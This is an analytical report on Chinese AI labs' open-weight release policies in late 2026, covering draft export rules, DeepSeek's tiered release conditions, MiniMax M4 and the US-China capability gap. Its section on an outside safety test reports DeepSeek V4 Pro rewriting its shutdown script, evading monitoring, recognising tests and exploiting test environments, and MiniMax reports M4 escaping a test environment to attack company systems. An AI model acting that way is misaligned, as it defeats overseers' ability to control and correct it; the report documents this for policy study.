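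The newspaper article suggests that an early ban on open releases is unlikely, because party newspapers seldom celebrate an activity that the government is about to forbid. However, the article does not bind the commerce ministry. It is also weaker evidence about individual models, because officials could praise open release in general and still hold back a model that worried them.

The announcement sets no date for the final catalogue. The revision that began in December 2022 took almost a year from draft to adoption, and the battery changes apparently took about six months, from January to July 2025. At those speeds the AI entries would take effect between April and October 2027. This forecast is uncertain because it rests on only two examples and because the ministry had already consulted the main companies before it published the draft. Registration continues until the entries take effect,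 so officials can see how many exports companies report, and for which models, before deciding how automatic the licences should be.

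## Limits that Chinese labs set on their own releases in late 2026

On 3 December 2026, while the commerce ministry's draft export rules were still pending, two Chinese companies announced limits of their own. DeepSeek published conditions that a model must meet before the company releases its weights, and MiniMax launched its M4 model with some capabilities withheld from the public. A week earlier, an outside group had published a safety test of DeepSeek's flagship model, and the results help explain why a lab might want such conditions.

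### An outside test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, wrote the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the report and paid a fee agreed in advance that did not depend on the results. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. This is about as much independence as a paid tester can have, though DeepSeek still chose the tester and the model. DeepSeek did not answer the South China Morning Post's request for comment, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*.

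The evaluation came too late to affect the release. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a page by the benchmarking company Vals AI, gives the release date as 13 August, so people had been able to download the model for more than three months by then. That November, by contrast, Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release, as Stan reports.

Concordia AI compared the August model with DeepSeek's April version, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. In all five areas it tested, the August model's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and the best proprietary models.

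| Area | Main finding for the August model |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Helps users find and exploit software flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Exceeds human baselines on some tests and may lower the knowledge needed for some work with both peaceful and harmful uses |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but less than the strongest models tested |
| Harmful manipulation | Makes covert attempts that are easier to spot than the April version's; avoids harmful persuasion much more than that version did, but clearly less than other models |
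| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods |

The most striking result was in the last area, where the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases when run without guardrails (the extra protections a provider puts around a model) and in 12% when run with them. A Chinese AI-safety group had described similar behaviour a month before, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The group found stronger controls than in earlier versions, but the model could still disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

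The 40% figure is hard to interpret because, as Concordia AI cautioned, the model often recognised it was being tested, especially on well-known tests of shutdown resistance and of misbehaviour by AI agents. A model that notices a test may behave better than it would in real use, which would make 40% too low, or it may treat the test as a puzzle without consequences and do things it would not do on a real system. The gap between 40% and 12% is probably more reliable than either number, since both come from the same kind of test. The testers also saw the model look up answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. They found few exact shortcuts of this kind but thought the tendency deserved attention.

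Deliberate attacks on the safeguards made a bigger difference, lowering safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area, when testers adapted their attacks to the model's responses. Guardrails raised scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, the model matched or outperformed comparable open-weight models. Stan notes that FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle.

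As with R1, the guardrails do not come with the downloaded weights. Concordia AI concluded that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities does not necessarily pose less risk once people can use it. Concordia AI's figures may understate the risk from downloaded copies because it tested the model only through an API, which cannot show how the model would behave after someone had retrained it.

DeepSeek had been less forthcoming a year earlier. In September 2025, Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, relayed a South China Morning Post report that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. Neither its scope nor its date became public. Experts told the newspaper that Chinese firms kept such results private because the authorities were alert to AI dangers and bad news could damage market confidence. DeepSeek gave up the option of keeping quiet about Concordia's evaluation,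 at least, by agreeing in advance not to block its findings.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December requires separate approvals for hosted access and open weights. It also requires the company to test every model whose weights it intends to publish with the service's guardrails removed. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the 12-page document. The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. These are the same as Concordia's five areas, except that DeepSeek combines chemistry and biology.

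In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models available through an API. It uses the comparison to place the new model at one of three levels.

| Level in a risk area | Capability of the new model | Conditions for publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
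| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of danger at which a developer says it must not release a model. DeepSeek refers to the red-line categories in a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute. Concordia has therefore helped define the dangers as well as test for them.

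刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for Yicai, explains that DeepSeek considers a model's capability, how it tends to behave, what resources it can use and where people will run it when assessing risk. For example, a model that can deceive is a different case from one that also tends to. DeepSeek also considers the benefits of openness, which lets defenders run a model on their own machines and outsiders build safety tools for it.

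### Two models under the policy

DeepSeek relies on expert judgment and has set no fixed numerical limits, but invented scores can illustrate how the levels work. Suppose the best open model scores 60 in every area and the best closed model scores 80.

The first candidate scores 50 in all four areas, which puts it at L1 in each. DeepSeek tests it without guardrails, applies its standard procedures and can publish the weights without asking the ethics committee. V4 Pro 0813 would apparently have fit this case, since Concordia found that it trailed the best open-weight models in every area.

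The argument for treating L1 models lightly is that an attacker can already download something stronger. This makes sense for skills such as finding software flaws, but less so for a model's own behaviour, because a weaker model that resists shutdown can still cause trouble for whoever runs it. DeepSeek's standard assessment includes tests of a model's tendencies, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a report from a Chinese news portal, so it might catch this resistance. But DeepSeek has not made public how often a model would have to rewrite its shutdown script to fail the assessment.

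The second candidate scores 82 in cyberattack and 50 in the other three areas. Its average of 58 would rank it below the best open model. But DeepSeek sets the level separately for each area, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports, and a single L3 triggers the strictest conditions. DeepSeek could still approve the model for hosted access, where it can filter requests. To publish the weights, it would have to show that the remaining danger was safely below the red line.

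If it could not, the company might pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capabilities, 凤凰网 reports. Removal would be difficult, because much of what helps a model find flaws in software also helps it write good software. Waiting might work better, because the second candidate would drop to L1 in cyberattack, without any change to the model, if the best open model later reached 85. An L3 rating can therefore end up only delaying a release, for a period that depends on what other labs publish.

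That dependence is the weak point of the scheme. L1 models do not need a red-line analysis, the only step that measures danger in absolute terms. If a rival carelessly published a model that was already over a red line, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one after only the standard assessment. Each lab could then cite the previous release to justify its own.

The levels can also shift depending on which closed models DeepSeek uses as references. American developers have limited some of their strongest models to trusted organisations. If DeepSeek compared itself only with models generally available through an API, it would reach L3 sooner than if it included everything its rivals had built. It may have trouble testing even the available models, since its researchers had to take o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports when they published R1.

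The levels also apply only to release, so they do not stop DeepSeek from training an L3 model and using it for research. The company may have other rules for models that only its staff use, since 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) quotes it as calling the policy an internal framework for a model's whole life cycle. American labs have recently gone further in limiting training. 刘 notes that OpenAI said it had paused some internal training to meet safety standards, and that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training for its next model from November to January.

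### The companies as their own judges

DeepSeek chooses the tests, reference models and experts, and decides whether a safety margin is large enough. It will record the margin internally but has not promised to publish the full analysis. Each released model's card must state which risks the company evaluated and why it decided to publish the model, but readers may be unable to check the reasoning.

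The ethics committee does little to answer this objection. According to 刘, it has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies, drawn from management, safety, legal, policy, model development, product and operations, and it can invite outside experts. Several of these departments have an interest in a successful launch. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of the teams that manage releases, which should make it harder for a product manager to soften a test result. But both report to the same company, and 刘 doubts whether firms will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

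DeepSeek's ethics committee is partly the government's idea. China's industry ministry and nine other agencies issued rules on AI ethics review on 3 April 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. (Some accounts date them to March.) The rules require companies whose AI work may raise ethical risks to set up an "artificial intelligence science and technology ethics committee", the same name DeepSeek uses. The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and the company must take steps to let it work independently.

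Under these rules, the person in charge of a project submits a plan for review before the project starts. The plan covers the algorithms, data sources, intended uses, likely risks and emergency measures. At least five committee members must attend a full review, and the committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it. Members consider the balance of risks and benefits, fairness, human control, transparency, accountability and privacy. They must usually review an approved project again within a year, and can suspend or end it.

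Government-organised experts re-examine three kinds of project after the company's own committee has approved them:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks

For a private company, the provincial authorities organise this second review and respond within 30 days. The company's committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion. A popular chatbot seems to belong in the second category. However, a project may skip the second review if it already needs registration or approval under other AI rules that include ethical requirements, and public chatbots generally need to register.

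The rules do not subject a decision to publish weights to outside review. They do not mention open-weight release, and the ability to carry out cyberattacks is not on the list for re-examination. A lab could comply without anything like DeepSeek's three levels, which is good evidence that the company devised the levels itself. The rules may still give officials more information than the public gets, because companies must register their committees on a national platform and file annual reports on their work.

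DeepSeek could partly answer the charge that it judges itself by hiring Concordia again, on the same terms, before its next release. No requirement to do so appears in press accounts of the policy. An outside test would be much more useful before publication than afterwards, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

### MiniMax M4

MiniMax released M4 on 3 December, according to 钛媒体's *M4给MiniMax续命*. MiniMax says the model has 2.74 trillion parameters, which is above the limit in the draft export rules, and places it at the frontier of both Chinese and open-source models. The model was not yet downloadable. That night, the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) that the company planned to publish the weights some weeks later.

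The public version will not do everything that MiniMax's own version can. The company will offer the withheld capabilities only to a small number of "compliant domestic research institutions", as Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports for Global Times. According to the same report, MiniMax found during testing and training that M4 could:

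- break modern, peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken
- find and repair many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely deployed open-source code
- combine several flaws to escape from a closed test environment, gain greater control of outside machines and attack MiniMax's own systems

MiniMax strengthened its internal defences after the last discovery. These are the company's own claims about a product it is selling, and describing a model as too powerful to release in full also helps to advertise it. But MiniMax had published some supporting evidence. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reports that in late November the company released papers and code for attacks on experimental cryptographic schemes, and that an internal model had helped to find the attacks.

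Publishing working attacks can be consistent with restricting the ability to find them. Few people depend on an experimental scheme, and its designers can learn from a published attack, but the same ability could do much more harm if someone used it on a scheme that protects bank accounts. Because MiniMax described the ability, outsiders know roughly what it is withholding, though not who will receive it or what "compliant" means.

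If the restriction depends on a server filter or on training M4 to refuse certain requests, it will be hard to maintain once the weights are public. Leaving the skills out of the public model would be safer. MiniMax built M4 by training specialist models in 28 fields and merging them, so it could perhaps omit a specialist, but a model that is good at programming would probably still find some flaws.

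### Safety, commerce and state direction

DeepSeek's levels look like a safety measure because they depend on four specific dangers. A lab that mainly wanted to protect its sales would withhold its best all-round model, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max. Under DeepSeek's policy, a model could match the leading closed ones at translation, writing and office work and still be at L1, so the policy could not explain a decision to keep such a model for the company's hosted service.

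The two motives will often favour the same decision. Customers pay a lot for programming ability, and models that program well tend to be good at cyberattacks too, so the models DeepSeek could sell most profitably are also the most likely to reach L3. Hosted-only release would then reduce the danger and also keep competitors from selling the model more cheaply. Without the safety-margin analysis, outsiders could not tell which motive had led to the decision.

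MiniMax's delay of a few weeks looks more commercially motivated. Moonshot and DeepSeek also offered models through their own services before publishing the weights, without giving a safety reason. A few weeks of exclusive sales would help MiniMax, whose M3 pricing had drawn heavy criticism half a year earlier, according to 钛媒体. The company could also use the time for safety work.

Chinese law explains MiniMax's choice of domestic recipients better than safety or commercial motives do. A company concerned only with safety would have reason to help the maintainers of the vulnerable software, many of whom work outside China, and a purely commercial seller would accept trustworthy foreign customers too. Both the 2021 rules on software flaws and the October export draft limit what a company may share with foreigners in this field. MiniMax could have decided on a domestic list to avoid legal trouble,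 without any official asking for one. Washington had already set an example by confining Anthropic's Mythos to trusted American organisations.

There is little direct evidence that officials ordered either company's limits. Liu Wei, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Ma that the new restrictions were "self-initiated" and did not mean that Chinese labs were abandoning open source. Global Times is a party newspaper and would be unlikely to contradict him. Its report adds that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly announced new safety restrictions. The similar timing could indicate official encouragement, but the companies could also be responding to similar test results and to one another.

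DeepSeek's stated aim of managing risks while preserving the benefits of openness resembles government language. Webster traces the official version to a 2014 statement by Xi that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. But almost any company with a safety policy would write something similar, so the resemblance is weak evidence of government influence. The document's removal from DeepSeek's website within a day is somewhat stronger evidence. Officials may have objected to it, but the company may also have wanted to correct or revise it.

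MiniMax's promised release will be a better test of its intentions. If the weights appear within weeks and outsiders find that M4 is much worse at spotting software flaws than at other programming tasks, the company will have given up some of the model's usefulness for safety or legal reasons. If the weights are months late while customers can buy the same restricted version through the API, commercial advantage or official pressure will be a more likely explanation.

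## Whether secrecy would grow as Chinese models reach the frontier

The strictest conditions in DeepSeek's release policy and the ranking test in the draft export rules apply only to models near the frontier, so their effect depends on how close Chinese labs are to it. The best published Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones, according to most measurements from 2026.

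### How far behind the published models are

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government test centre, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It treated models like students sitting one long exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model therefore solves half of the tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI (2026) estimated abilities and difficulties together and put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference raises the odds roughly thirteenfold, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

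To convert the score gap into months, CAISI fitted trend lines to the leading American and Chinese models. The American line was about eight months ahead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes a problem that trend lines avoid: labs release models in jumps, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. Suppose an American lab scores 148 in January and 154 in April, and a Chinese lab reaches 150 in July. The gap is six months counting from the weaker American model and three from the stronger one. A straight line between the two American scores passes 150 in February, which gives a gap of five months.

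On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old, a better result than CAISI found. CAISI had chosen its tests before it saw any results, and some of those tests had never been public. In mathematics contests, V4 Pro came within a few points of GPT-5.5, whose scores were close to the maximum. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

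Gaps expressed as percentages can be misleading. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures of 9% for May and 6% for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3% in October. The Stanford figure clearly does not belong to the same series as the others. A difference of a few per cent can also hide a large gap in ability if the tests are too easy for both models.

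The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the gap more simply. It finds the older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counts the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. One network, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) adds results for a second Chinese model.

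| Tester and subject | Chinese model | American model of similar ability | Gap in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, general ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

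AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so Chinese labs appear to have caught up somewhat in hacking. But the gap depends heavily on the task. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, yet on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when released.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was stronger than either model. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on a test of building attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with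 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times.

A later ranking seems to conflict with Concordia AI's finding that V4 Pro trailed the best open-weight models in cyberattack. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reports that in October DeepSeek came second overall in a cybersecurity evaluation and first among publicly available models. The evaluations may have covered different skills. The governments also tested American models with their outer safeguards switched off, whereas a commercial tester who cannot do this may record refusals as failures.

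Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates that open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed models by an average of 4 months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. The previous estimate, from October 2025, was 3 months, so on this measure open models had not been catching up.

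Index points do not convert neatly into time. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would equal nearly seven months, not four. A few large jumps by closed models could produce both numbers. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, gives K3 158 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 163, which at the same rate puts K3 about four months behind in July. Interconnects similarly estimated a gap of three to five months, down from six to nine.

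K3 may have nearly closed the gap in some office and programming work, but its results on the government hacking tests rule this out as a general claim. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) made the general claim in its headline, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining difference at "a matter of weeks". Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, came fourth in October on the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model, according to 박.

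The gap may now widen again. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese labs had used such centres abroad to train on Nvidia chips they could not import. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

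Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, and also blames the state of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. A nine-month lag would undo most of the progress AISI measured. The figure is still a forecast, because the rule is a few weeks old and a large model takes months to train.

### What release dates leave out

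All these figures compare models that labs chose to release. A lab's best model is at least as good as the best one it has released, and may be better. This is true of both Chinese and American labs, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than the published one.

If L is the gap between two release dates, and each lab kept its model for some time after finishing it, the gap between the dates on which they finished is:

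real gap = L + American delay − Chinese delay

Suppose the published gap is four months, the American lab waited two months before release, and the Chinese lab waited two weeks. The real gap is then five and a half months. If the Chinese lab had instead waited three months, the real gap would be three months.

*It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum comment from spring 2026, applies this reasoning to Kimi K2.6. The model appeared two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and scored slightly higher on Artificial Analysis's index. But Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model in February, two months before announcing it. The commenter assumed that Moonshot released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it, and so put the real gap at about six months. That assumption is reasonable for a startup that needs customers, but outsiders cannot check it. If Moonshot starts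 holding finished models back for longer, the gap between released models will stay the same or grow while the real gap shrinks.

### Why a follower publishes and a leader might stop

The usual argument that Chinese openness will fade has four steps:

1. A lab that is behind needs attention, users and staff, and free weights attract all three.
2. It gives little away, because the labs ahead of it already have something better.
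3. A lab that is ahead gives every competitor its best model and gives its own customers a free substitute.
4. As a follower catches up, publishing therefore costs it more, and at some point it should stop.

OpenAI's return to open weights in 2025, when its lead was shrinking, offers some support.

The argument is less convincing about when the change should come. A lab that has only caught up still tells the American leaders little by publishing, since their models are just as good. Catching up matters more for pricing. At the developers' list prices, one run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. While a lab's model is clearly worse, the lab has to charge less anyway, so it loses little when other companies host the weights. Once the model is as good as any, the lab could charge full price, but releasing the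 weights for free would let competitors undercut it.

DeepSeek's record also counts against the argument that leaders become secretive. It was ahead in efficiency in 2024 and 2025 and published its inventions in enough detail for Chinese competitors such as Z.ai to use them. These competitors matter at least as much to a Chinese lab as OpenAI does, so if the argument were right, DeepSeek should have stopped publishing its methods long ago. Liang Wenfeng may care less about protecting a lead than other founders do, in which case the argument could still hold for companies run by people with more ordinary commercial aims.

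Chinese labs may also never become leaders on their present path. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish homegrown Chinese capability from capability that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other means. SCSP reports that Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of collecting at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models, of which it attributes 28.8 million to operators linked to Alibaba. SCSP notes that these are Anthropic's own figures, and that one cannot tell from benchmark scores how much of China's progress came from copying. But a lab that learns largely from a competitor's answers will find it easier to approach that competitor than to pass it. If distillation matters as much as tilmanr and Schaeffer think, Chinese labs could remain close followers for years and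 continue to have a follower's reasons to publish.

If the chip rule pushes Chinese labs further behind, they should, by this argument, go on publishing for longer. They would also have fewer chips for serving customers, which is another reason to let people run the models themselves.

So far, Chinese labs have kept releasing weights as the gap has narrowed, but some have attached more conditions. Moonshot's licence for K3 is much stricter than its licence for K2, and MiniMax is keeping some of M4's abilities from the public. This is roughly what one would expect at an early stage if the argument is right, because labs would change licence terms and release dates before they stopped releasing weights.

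The formal rules fit less well with the idea that secrecy grows to protect a technical lead, even though several of them begin to apply at or near the frontier. DeepSeek's L3 level depends on four kinds of danger, not on how valuable a model is. The top-ten test in the draft export rules singles out leading models, but the draft is more lenient about publishing them than about selling them privately, which does little to protect a lead.

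### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster asks why Chinese officials have allowed so many open releases. Openness has served them well. It showed that China was not as far behind as many people, probably including the officials themselves, had thought. It also put Chinese technology into everyday use abroad, may bring business to Chinese cloud companies, and undercuts the prices of American developers, whose government is trying to hold China back.

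Webster thinks open models are unlikely to frighten the Communist Party by helping dissidents, though many people predict that they eventually will. Anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to use platforms that check identities and monitor what users say, however they write their messages. Developers also train some political restrictions into the weights. A dissident could run an open model privately, but the strongest ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to work at full capacity. This reasoning is persuasive for organised dissent inside China, though a ban that officials justified mainly by political content in open models would count against it.

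Webster considers a cyber threat to Chinese interests a much more plausible trigger, though it had not yet changed policy by August 2026. The timing of K3's release supports this. The British and American testers published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They warned that K3 could sometimes attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying. Chinese officials could read this warning, and the release still went ahead. Either they thought the danger tolerable or they were not yet judging individual models by their cyber risk. If a freely downloadable model helped someone seriously damage Chinese networks and the next equally capable model still came out on schedule, that would be strong evidence against Webster's second hypothesis.

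Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, expects open release to reach its limit at roughly the level of Anthropic's Mythos. He told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that as open models approach that level of risk, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release. Outsiders can test whether a model has reached that level. In CAISI's July results, an early version of Mythos scored 57% on the test of building attacks from browser flaws, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. K3 scored 32% in a slightly later set of tests, still well below Mythos. Witzke's prediction would be wrong if a Chinese lab openly released a model that matched Mythos on tests like this one, with its hacking skills intact and no objection from officials.

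MiniMax's M4 could become the first such case. The company already says it will withhold some of the model's hacking abilities. This fits the outcome Witzke predicted, but it is unclear whether the government or the company will make the decision.

Matt Sheehan reads "control" in Xi's July speech as covering more than an AI system going rogue. If he is right, officials could invoke it to restrict even a model that behaves exactly as its users want. Almost any restriction would seem to confirm so broad a reading. The reading would look doubtful only if Beijing let Chinese labs publish their strongest models for several years, through real incidents, without adding any condition.

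Catherine Thorbecke, a columnist, takes a middle position in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). Written a week after the October draft, the column argues that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it can. Thorbecke points out that startups and research institutions abroad now depend on these models and would suffer if the supply stopped. The column describes the draft well, since the draft gives officials advance notice of a release without forbidding it. The threat is weaker than it sounds, though, because users would keep every model they had already downloaded and lose only its successors. A refused licence for an open release in the next few months would contradict Thorbecke's claim that Beijing is not cutting off supply. The claim that Beijing is making clear it can do so would look wrong if the final catalogue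 exempted open weights altogether.

In July, Hsiao (2026) thought in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* that Beijing was moving towards restricting foreign access to its best models, in line with recent moves in Washington. The October draft instead left foreigners free to use any Chinese model through hosted access. Hsiao's broader point, that both governments increasingly treat top models as strategic assets, holds up better.

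### Whether companies would close first

A company could withhold its best weights before any official asked it to, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max. Webster lists many benefits of openness but says only that it is "maybe still" a path to revenue.

Pressure from shareholders is growing. According to CAISI, Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and by mid-July 2026 the stock market valued it at $65 billion, about nine times its value when it listed in January. Investors who pay about 600 times annual revenue expect sales to grow enormously. Moonshot has told investors that it also plans to list in Hong Kong, according to a Bloomberg report cited in thezvi's *On Kimi K3*. Moonshot's tighter licence for K3 suits a company preparing to list.

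Z.ai is also the best counterexample, because it published GLM-5.2 five months after its listing. The model was probably the strongest open-weight model in the world at the time, and the company's value rose with its reputation. Releasing weights for free can therefore raise a company's share price before it brings in much revenue. The expectation that labs will close their models for commercial reasons would look wrong if Moonshot listed and then released the weights of its next flagship on launch day, under a licence that let large cloud companies host it for free. It would look right if two or three labs moved their best models to hosted access only, without giving a safety reason or facing a new rule that required it.

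Open models have diplomatic and commercial value to the state, which is the usual argument for expecting openness to last. This value gives officials a good reason to want some strong open models, but slightly older or weaker ones would serve nearly as well, because most factories and hospitals in developing countries do not need the best model. Officials could therefore keep the diplomatic benefits while companies held back their newest work, much as Alibaba already does.

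The clearest evidence against lasting openness would be a final export catalogue without automatic licences for open releases, or long delays in licensing those releases while downloads abroad were still rising. In either case, officials would be giving up influence.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described a much more drastic course. In it, China's leaders begin to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. The country's companies start sharing their discoveries with one another, and most new chips go to a single secure site beside a nuclear power station. Within about a year, the best researchers have joined a collective led by DeepCent, a fictional company about six months behind the leading American lab.

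That gap was a good guess. Some of the government's behaviour also moved in the direction the scenario described, as officials began to control researchers' travel and screen investors. But by December 2026 the scenario's central event, a merger of the developers into a state project, had not visibly begun. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax had separate owners, competed for customers and published models that their rivals could copy. Z.ai and MiniMax had also sold shares to the public, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it planned to merge them soon. The merger could still happen, since the scenario does not have it complete until 2027, but another round of separate flagship releases in the first half of that year would make it very hard to believe.

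### Evidence about hidden models

Most of these forecasts concern closure. A lab that wants to sell hosted access has good reason to advertise how capable its model is, so commercial pressure leads labs to close their models but not to conceal them. A lab would need another motive to conceal a model, such as a state customer that wants a secret advantage, or fear of how Washington would react.

Chinese labs use some models that the public cannot, including the early R1-series model that DeepSeek used to help train V3, the specialist models it used to train V3.2 and V4, and an internal model that MiniMax used to help find cryptographic attacks. The developers disclosed each of these models, usually within weeks or months. These examples do not show whether any Chinese lab has a secret model far stronger than its published ones, because a lab that wanted to hide one would not have described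 it.

Indirect evidence does not suggest that Chinese labs had begun to hold back their best work by mid-2026. According to thezvi, K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. If labs had begun holding back, published models should have started to fall below that line, unless Chinese progress had sped up enough to make up the difference. This evidence is weak because it rests on one unofficial score.

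The chip shortage also makes a large secret model expensive, because a lab that trains one without selling it uses scarce computing power and earns nothing from it. Moonshot could hardly afford this if its releases are already slowing. Alibaba and ByteDance could afford it more easily, as could a lab working for the state.

Fear of Washington may grow as Chinese models improve. That fear apparently led the supercomputing centres to keep their best machines off the public ranking, and the new chip rule gives AI labs a similar reason to look less capable than they are. But MiniMax advertised M4's hacking abilities two weeks after the rule took effect, so at least one leading lab evidently thought the publicity was worth the risk.

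The chip rule will make concealment harder to detect. If published Chinese models fall below their trend in 2027, the cause could be a lack of computing power or a decision to hide the best models, and benchmark scores would look the same either way. Company accounts might help distinguish the two. Z.ai and MiniMax have to report their spending to shareholders, so steadily rising research costs alongside weaker or rarer releases would be suspicious. DeepSeek and Moonshot do not publish such accounts.
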